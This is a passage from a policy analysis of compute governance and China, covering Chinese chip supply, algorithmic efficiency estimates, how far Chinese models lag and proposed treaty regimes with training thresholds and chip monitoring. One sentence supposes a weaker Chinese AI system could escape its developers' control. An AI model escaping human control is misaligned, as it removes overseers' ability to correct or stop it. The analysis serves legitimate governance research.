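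DeepSeek will probably want some of the cluster for testing ideas on smaller models before it commits to a long run, and for serving its users. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate is that Chinese companies use about seven times as many chips for serving users as for training, averaged over the year. The estimate for all Chinese training in a year is 298 million H100e-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, which is less than the compute used to train Grok 4 alone. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with China having many more chips than it uses for training.

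| What the developer uses | H100e | Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 30% | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| The same without the 950PRs | 500,000 | 30% | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 80,000 | 30% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of that cluster | 40,000 | 30% | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Half of it, at LongCat's apparent utilisation | 40,000 | 15% | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The bottom row is a fortieth of the top row, but five times the size of the largest known training run on Chinese chips.

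Larger clusters are harder to keep running. The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop all of them until engineers reload a saved copy of the model. If an average chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 would lose one about every 53 minutes, and a cluster of 160,000 about every 16 minutes. Meituan seems to have managed these failures with 50,000 chips, and it had experience from an earlier model, which it trained on over 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes methods for keeping that earlier training stable and reproducible.

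The network is a bigger unknown. Because its chips are slow, Huawei connects more of them into each system, up to 8,192 in the one due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Any chip in the Nvidia rack can send data to any other at full speed, while in Huawei's system data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this matters. DeepSeek's cluster would need about 20 of these systems, connected by a slower network. The failure of R2 is a reason to doubt that training on such a cluster will go smoothly in 2027.

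However, software can improve quickly once good engineers have to depend on it. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to find and help fix faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this could speed up the software's progress, although Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Pooling China's chips

A government could get much closer to the top of that table by taking chips from many companies and giving them to one project. The AI Futures Project included this possibility in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. But American chips were spread across many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's compute and didn't use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

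In the scenario, China starts to centralise its compute in 2026 and soon has 10% of the world's total in a single national project. The leading American project has 15% to 20%. The United States has five times as much compute as China nationally, but its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's, and China stays only three to six months behind. The group considered these assumptions generous to China, because China pools two-thirds of its chips within a year or two while the United States barely centralises.

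Epoch AI's later figures support the claim that American compute is dispersed. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and non-language AI. By these figures, China's 1.8 million domestic H100e roughly equaled OpenAI's total compute. A project that could have used all of them would have been among the best-equipped in the world.

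The scenario's estimate of China's share has proved less accurate. ChinaTalk's 14% is close to the scenario's 15%, but it includes chips rented abroad, which Beijing can't requisition. Chips inside China account for 9%, so pooling two-thirds of them would give only 6%. Without new Chinese chips, that 9% would fall below 4% within a year, and pooling two-thirds would then give less than 3%.

Meanwhile, the leading American developers are gaining a larger share of compute without any government order. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a competitor's data centre, xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. A Chinese pool would therefore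 compare best with its American rivals if China formed it soon.

The project would also take chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent need for paying customers, which would shut down services that Chinese businesses rely on. The pooled chips would be in different places, and Nvidia's and Huawei's run different software, so the project would probably get less than 30% utilisation. Some of the chips would be better used for experiments or for serving users than for one enormous run. The Chinese government has overruled these companies on chips before, as it did with the H200, but taking away chips they already have would be a far bigger step.

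Whether China would pool its companies' chips in a national project matters most if the bloc pauses. Suppose the bloc stopped at a capability that had needed a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In the table's two DeepSeek cases, a developer could manage 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the full cluster or 5 × 10²⁵ with half of it at low utilisation, so it would need 11 to 40 times as much compute to match that run. With no new chips and the made-up threefold yearly efficiency gain from the catch-up formula, closing that gap would take 2.2 to 3.4 years. A national project that could use the equivalent of Huawei's entire 2026 output at 30% utilisation would already have enough compute. It would still have to work out how to build the model, but a shortage of chips would no longer delay it. If the bloc relies on China's companies staying separate, it is relying on a Chinese policy that its own pause would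 give Beijing a reason to change.

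## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency and of the Chinese lag

A shortage of chips holds a developer back less each year as methods and data improve. The examples so far assumed a hypothetical threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. Researchers' estimates of the actual yearly gain range from about 3× to about 60×. An outsider with a 25th of the leader's compute would need three years to catch up at the lowest estimate and nine months at the highest.

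### How researchers measure efficiency

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 and how well each predicts the next word of some standard texts. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

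where the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, and looked for the rates of improvement that best fitted the results. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, which is a gain of 2.8× a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3×.

That estimate covers only pre-training. It leaves out post-training, including training models to reason at length before answering, which accounts for much of the progress since 2024.

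A later study, also led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, uses a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes built to the same recipe. They had 12, all from Meta's Llama series, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

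The result depends heavily on k. If compute contributes less to capability than assumed, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The three Llama generations taken separately give 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement discussed earlier. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the model that had reached that score with the least training compute at each date, and drew a line through those models instead of using the scaling law. The slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His best guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

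Scher's figure is higher partly because he measures how quickly others can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers have advantages that the leader lacks when it tries to go further. They know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

Wasteful early models can also distort the method's estimates. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of his scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in AI methods. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, so Scher removed both. The average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

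Two other biases are harder to remove. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Scher's method also counts only training compute, although reasoning models use a lot of compute when they answer. A developer with few chips might therefore train such a model with little compute but struggle to run many copies of it.

Scher and his critic disagreed more about the method than the numbers. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models with a twentieth of its training compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, though he thought the benchmark scores would exaggerate the real progress.

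Ho reviewed all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though he warned that it could easily change. For catching up, 3× looks too low because it leaves out post-training and help from the leader, and 60× looks too high because a few unusual models influence it so much. A range of 6× to 20× seems reasonable, but a regime should not depend on that range being right.

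### Where the gains come from

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At 10× a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient over that period, and Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain a gain that large. He thinks better training data, including data generated by other models, accounts for a large part of it.

Distillation alone can save a great deal of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable for a follower that didn't train the teacher itself.

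Some methods also help more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a developer with a thirtieth of the compute got about a quarter of the gain.

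If future methods behave like this, a Chinese developer with far fewer chips will benefit less from them than its American rivals, and the usual estimates will overstate how fast it catches up. But Gundlach and colleagues ran only tiny experiments and extrapolated to runs of 10²³ FLOP, while DeepSeek and Meituan already train at 10²⁵ FLOP. The advantage of scale also varies a lot between methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, but finds that multi-query attention, a later refinement, saves no training compute.

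Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress came in a few big jumps separated by long periods of small refinements. The switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gains they measured at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms. A steady yearly rate is therefore only an average, and an outsider might make little progress for two years and then close most of the gap in a few months.

### From a compute gap to a catch-up time

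In t years, a yearly efficiency gain of g cuts the compute needed by a factor of gᵗ. An outsider with no new chips catches up when gᵗ equals R, the compute gap, so the earlier catch-up formula reduces to

t = ln R / ln g.

This example uses R = 25, roughly Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in computing power made in 2026. In the last column, the outsider's compute doubles every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Catch-up time with no new chips | Catch-up time if chips double yearly |
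|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 6× | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 16× | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 60× | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |

New chips shorten the wait by more than a year in the first row and by about six weeks in the last. When methods improve very quickly, it matters less whether China can expand production.

Fast efficiency gains also make chip controls less valuable. Controls that left the outsider with a quarter as much compute would raise R from 25 to 100. This would give the bloc another 15 months if efficiency grew 3× a year, about nine months at 6×, and only four at 60×.

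The formula assumes that the bloc really stops and that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after the leading companies have stopped looking for better methods. The second assumption is doubtful. A 25-fold difference in national chip output is also a poor guide to the difference between two training runs, but 25 is at least plausible, because the earlier comparison of DeepSeek's planned cluster with a frontier run gave a gap of 11 to 40 times.

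### Why the largest developers usually get there first

Falling compute requirements don't necessarily let followers close the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spender, can do more with the same budget.

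Pilz, Heim and Brown imagine a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some capability X. As methods improve, the large developer reaches X first, then the medium-sized one, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches X, the large developer has a more capable model. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first among the developers with the most compute. They conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

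This is probably the best theoretical argument for starting a regime without China. It works well if the regime requires safety tests and otherwise lets the bloc's developers keep growing. Those developers find the dangerous capabilities first, and governments can prepare before others catch up.

The argument works less well if the regime stops the leading developers from advancing. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a similar case, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up. A legal limit on capability would also let others catch up, but a Chinese developer outside the regime could then exceed the limit.

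The bloc could still use its extra chips to run more copies of its models than China could, for example to find and fix software flaws. Pilz, Heim and Brown make the same point about leaders who have reached a ceiling, but, like Barnett and Scher, they warn that defence may not work well in biology.

A limit on capability can also weaken early warning. If the limit works, a developer outside the bloc will train the first model that shows the dangerous capability, and that developer may not test for the danger or tell anyone. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

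A limit on training compute works differently, because the bloc's developers can keep improving their methods under it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP. DeepSeek's planned cluster could perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the bloc would have more than five times as much compute per run. If DeepSeek's cluster doubled every year, it would need about two and a half years to reach the limit. Better methods wouldn't shorten that time as long as both sides had them. China's small chip output matters most under this kind of limit, although a national project that pooled China's chips could exceed the limit much sooner.

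But a limit that leaves the bloc ahead in this way would do little to pause capability gains. If algorithmic efficiency improves 6× a year, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would be equivalent to a run 36 times as large today. To hold capability still, the regime would have to keep lowering the limit until it fell below the compute Chinese developers could use. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose is already below that level.

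### How far behind Chinese models are

Measured lags give an estimate of catch-up time that doesn't require knowing anyone's compute. If Chinese models are eight months behind American ones and the Americans stop now, the Chinese models should catch up in about eight months, provided Chinese developers keep up their pace.

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which uses the *Rosetta Stone* method. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, makes similar comparisons with its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber skills only.

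| Measurement | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese with American | Broad index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open with closed | Broad index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Open with closed | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

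The last two rows measure the gap between open and closed models. This gap can differ from China's lag, though the two are often treated as the same because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, including both that AISI names, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese company can keep its best model closed, and Anthropic thinks more of them are starting to. China would then be closer to the frontier than its open models suggest. An American company could also release a strong open model, which would shrink the open-closed gap even if Chinese models had not improved.

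The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro is about two months behind. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, found it about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. V4 Pro matches the best American models in mathematics contests, where all of them score above 90%, but does much worse on tests that developers couldn't easily prepare for. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

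Cyber results also vary with task length. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that on 70 tests of narrow skills in AISI's study, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer in simulated attacks with many steps. If the main fear is an AI that carries out long plans on its own, the narrow tests probably understate China's lag.

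The same set of scores can produce different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI finds that open models were on average four months and 8 index points behind closed ones in 2026. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The estimates differ because scores rise in jumps as models are released, and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure from the leading model just above the follower, from the one just below it, or between trend lines fitted to both groups. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which do seem less likely to be skewed by accidents of release timing.

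In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models in a test of web design and similar coding. But K3 was well behind at the harder task of exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI calls its own comparison preliminary because K3's cyber score comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

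Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further than Axios and says the gap has "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Its evidence includes a lead of just 2.7% for Anthropic's best model in March. Such a percentage is hard to use here because the designers of a regime need to know how long the lead lasts, and two models can score nearly the same on an easy test but be a year apart on a hard one.

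Most of these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released. China's lag behind those is longer, perhaps by several months.

Seven or eight months is therefore the best available estimate of the general lag, and it is shorter than almost every catch-up time in the table based on a 25-fold gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro helps to explain why. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, around a fifth of Grok 4's. Eight months later, V4 Pro reached the same level as GPT-5 with about 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenfold reduction in eight months is a rate of 32× a year. At 3× a year, the same reduction would have taken more than two years. The 32× rate comes from one pair of models and two rough compute figures, but it fits Scher's range much better than it fits the older estimates.

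### Would China slow down if the bloc did?

If Chinese developers move this quickly because they copy American ones, a pause in the United States might slow them too. *America First*, a newsletter post written after K3's release, makes this argument but calls it speculation. It notes that people often claim both that China would overtake a slower America and that China progresses by imitating American models. If the second claim is right, the first is less of a worry, and the United States might be able to slow AI without a treaty.

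American companies publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff changing jobs, and independent discovery. American developers have also adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered. Chinese developers probably don't depend much on American open weights, because the strongest open models are now largely Chinese.

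The remaining possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic sells such models and wants the government to stop the copying, so its account needs independent support, and the test results provide a little. A model trained mostly by distillation might well do best on familiar problems and worse on new ones, as V4 Pro does. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weak cyber results. But tuning a model to public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern.

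Some evidence also suggests that distillation isn't the main source of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and still found a gain of 6× a year. Scher notes that their results barely change when those models are included. However, companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models probably remained in the data.

Even if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, a pause wouldn't necessarily slow their approach to the level where the bloc stopped, because they could go on learning from the American models already at that level. Once they reached it, though, they would have no stronger American models to distill. Ho explains that distillation makes it cheaper to match the strongest existing model but doesn't let a developer surpass it with the same compute. So China would probably catch up at about its usual speed and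 then find further progress harder.

How much harder depends on how much of China's efficiency gain comes from the leaders. Suppose methods now improve 6× a year and half of that progress, measured in logarithms, would disappear without American research. China's own gain would then be √6, or about 2.4× a year. If its developers also doubled their compute every year, the combined gain would be 4.9×. At the American frontier, compute for the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and multiplying that by the 6× from better methods gives about 27×. If capability rises with the logarithm of this combined figure, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assume, the world's frontier would move about half as fast as it does now (ln 4.9 / ln 27 = 0.48). Even if China could keep up the full 6× alone, the frontier would move at only three-quarters of its present speed, because China would be adding compute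 more slowly.

Anthropic gives a reason to expect the slower of these. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which require chips. A country with little compute would discover less, especially once AI systems do much of the research. However, the Chinese government might put far more money and chips into the attempt if it saw a chance to lead.

The bloc could also make copying harder by delaying releases. *America First* notes that companies can slow the release of new capabilities while continuing to develop them internally. If a regime held back each new model for three months of safety tests, Chinese developers would have to wait three more months to start distilling it. This delay would be a useful side effect of a regime that aims at safe conduct. Holding back models would help a pause less, because Chinese companies have already had access to the models released so far.

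## Proposed regimes with and without China

Some plans for governing AI through compute start with the United States and its allies and leave China for later, while others put the United States and China jointly in charge. The choice depends mostly on how much AI development the plan is meant to stop.

### Plans that start with allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement with three parts. Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members. They would also stop non-members from undercutting the rules, mainly by withholding chips from them, and perhaps also large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

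O'Keefe sets no training threshold. Governments would watch the companies that use the most compute, test their models and regulate the ones with dangerous capabilities. Governments wouldn't have to guess how much compute is dangerous, but they would discover a dangerous capability only after somebody had trained the model.

O'Keefe doesn't exclude China on principle. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they followed the rules, and he leaves open whether members must be democracies. If China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, he writes, the scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". He doesn't say how many chips would count as success. He notes that China might offer developing countries AI technology with fewer conditions,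 so members would have to be generous to compete. Generosity is risky, because a state could take the chips or models and then leave.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a regime in which each member country would regulate training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few of the largest models. Developers would assess the risks before a run, protect the model from theft and submit it to safety tests before release. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check that each country enforced the rules.

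A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency hadn't found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. According to Belfield, the chip agreement needs only a few active participants: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would join to keep buying chips. Members would also have a reason to cut off any "compute haven", a country that attracted AI developers with lax rules.

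Belfield thinks that including every country with frontier developers could reduce the risk that some undercut others on safety. He still expects the agency to leave China out, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and American fears of espionage. Both he and O'Keefe rely on chip controls to keep China away from the frontier, and neither claims that an unregulated China would be harmless.

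A regime without China could work if Belfield is right about how large frontier training runs will become. He thinks the largest run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on tens of millions of H100-equivalents. In the optimistic case for Huawei's output that year, all of its new chips could do 3 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, at most a fifth of what that run would use. But Belfield acknowledges that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such huge clusters unnecessary.

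### Would withholding chips backfire?

Belfield concedes that a country denied chips has more reason to smuggle them, to find methods that need less compute and to build its own supply chain, but argues that American export controls already create these incentives. He adds that most assessments had found fairly little smuggling, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

Belfield's view of the supply chain has held up reasonably well, since Huawei will probably make under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and still depends partly on foreign memory. His view of smuggling now looks too relaxed. The later estimates of smuggled computing power at the end of 2025 were 452,000 and 660,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation, a 90-day run at Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 43,000 H100e, so the smuggled chips would be enough for at least ten such runs at once,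 if their owners could bring them together.

Low-compute training methods are the hardest of the three problems, and Belfield has no separate answer to them. Nobody can recall a method once it is published, whereas customs officers can at least try to stop a shipment of chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the compute.

His general reply also doesn't show that a safety agreement would work, only that it might not make matters much worse if the export controls already push China towards self-sufficiency. His better point is that the agreement would let China get chips by accepting safety checks, which the controls didn't allow. This offer has lost some of its value since 2024, because the United States has licensed H200 sales without requiring China to join any agreement.

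Belfield mentions a compromise in which chipmakers limit how fast their chips can exchange data. Buyers could then run finished models but would struggle to build a large training cluster, so members could sell these chips to countries they didn't fully trust. The limit would have to be much tighter than the one on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had slowed that chip's connections to stay within the export limits, but DeepSeek still trained a leading model on it.

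### Keeping a lead without binding rules

Anthropic's policy paper compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic wants the longer lead because it thinks democracies should set the rules for powerful AI. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects these talks to go best when the United States is well ahead. The paper proposes no training threshold and no binding rules on what American companies must do with the lead. Its policies could therefore allow more time to create a safety regime, but would not establish one.

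A 24-month lead may be unachievable. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If R is 11 in the catch-up formula and efficiency improves 6× to 20× a year, the lead is 10 to 16 months without new Chinese chips and 8 to 12 months if China's compute doubles every year. Even without new Chinese chips, a two-year lead would require 36 to 400 times as much compute as China has. These figures are rough because national totals are a poor guide to the size of single training runs. Stopping distillation would also slow China's efficiency gains and lengthen the lead, which helps explain why Anthropic wants both stronger restrictions and an end to distillation.

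Even if the United States kept its lead, a weaker Chinese system could still attack a power grid or escape its developers' control. The United States would eventually want China to stay below certain capabilities and would need a way to check. China would want the same assurance about the United States. A lead gives the bloc time and bargaining power to negotiate an agreement on verified limits for both countries.

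In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose a bloc of democracies, mainly for strategic reasons. They expect power shortages and local opposition to limit how many data centres the United States can build, so they want the bloc's members to pool sites, electricity and money to stay ahead of China. The coalition would be a loose network with no formal structure. Its members would do joint safety research and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that the United States and its allies can't indefinitely stop authoritarian states from developing powerful AI, so the coalition alone would not be enough for a regime that aims at prevention.

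It would, however, bring together the governments that control the chip supply chain. But they would be cooperating to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they don't want to speed up the worldwide buildout overall, but their main advice to democracies is to get data centres running sooner. In their financial model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $178 million, nearly 2% of its lifetime value. If fitting monitoring equipment took three months, a member that didn't require it would have an advantage in attracting data centres, and could become the kind of compute haven Belfield describes, inside the bloc.

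### An agreement led by the United States and China

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts.
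- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded the main limit, and many were free to download. Governments can't recall those, but they may be able to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

Within 120 days, members would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

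Inspectors would also track new chips from the factories that make the memory and processors to the data centres that install them. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If China joined, these rules would apply to SMIC and CXMT. If China stayed out, the bloc could still know little about the fastest-growing part of China's chip supply, even if it counted every American and Taiwanese chip.

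Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in monitored data centres, unless members banned that too. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its data centres or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other countries in or suppress their AI projects. A coalition without China would have to be ready to threaten China itself, which has nuclear weapons. That is a reason to include China even if it makes few chips.

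Membership would also give China a great deal of power. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. The council must approve any surprise inspection, so under the draft either country could apparently block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by relying on each side's intelligence services and on protection for whistleblowers. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but a refusal is weaker evidence than what an inspection could find.

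Espionage, one of Belfield's reasons for expecting China to be left out, might be less of a problem here than in a looser regime. Chinese inspectors would see the code only for runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be far behind the frontier and use approved methods. If the regime allowed frontier training, they would need access to American companies' most valuable secrets. But the existing frontier models would still be running in monitored data centres, and a spy could try to steal them.

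A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the two powers could install switches in each other's clusters so that either could shut down the other's chips.

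### Why low thresholds make a small stock matter

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that governments need only track new chips, because these will soon outnumber the old ones. They answer that the existing chips, even if they become a small share of the total, are enough to train a dangerous system. The strength of this answer depends on how much compute such a system requires.

The next table again assumes 90-day runs at 30% utilisation, and uses the count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters are to find.

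| Size of run, FLOP | H100e needed | Runs that China's chips could support at once | Could foreign intelligence find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the draft's ban) | 430 | 4,200 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ (Belfield's threshold) | 43,000 | 40 | Probably |
| 2 × 10²⁷ (about the frontier in mid-2026) | 870,000 | 2 | Almost certainly |

If the regime found 99.9% of the chips in China, the missing 0.1% would be 1,800 H100e, enough for four illegal training runs at once. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the same chips would need about six years to complete one illegal run. China's small share of world output therefore offers a good deal of protection at the 10²⁶ threshold, but none at the regime's lower one.

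The visibility of clusters matters as much as the number of chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 H100e are easy to spot and that intelligence services can probably track those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A regime with a high threshold could therefore monitor China from outside, even if it couldn't stop what it found. Finding a cluster of 430 would probably require Chinese officials to search for it using sales records, interviews and the police. The draft therefore needs China's cooperation even if China makes no more chips.

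A Chinese company could rent about 760 H100s, the limit under the American rule, and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 51 days without anyone needing a licence.

Scher and colleagues would also ban most research into better training methods, because each improvement means inspectors have to worry about smaller amounts of compute. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection, or within 15 months at 10× a year. A research ban that left out China would be weak, since Chinese researchers could publish methods for everyone to use. To estimate how many people have the relevant skills, Scher and colleagues add up the contributors listed for six leading models. Of the 2,708 contributors, 544, or a fifth, are listed for the three Chinese models. This measure is crude, because companies have different rules about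 whom to list and some publish no list, but it suggests that China has a larger share of the researchers than of the chips.

One hidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP probably wouldn't be a disaster. Scher and colleagues chose that limit because they expect models trained below it with current methods to be safe. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, was trained with about three times as much compute. The limit leaves a margin for mistakes and for progress that the research ban fails to stop.

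The low limit also means China's signature wouldn't be enough. At 2025 prices, 430 H100s cost roughly $14 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford, so Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world.

### Which steps come first

| Proposal | Aim | First members | Training threshold | Treatment of non-members | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
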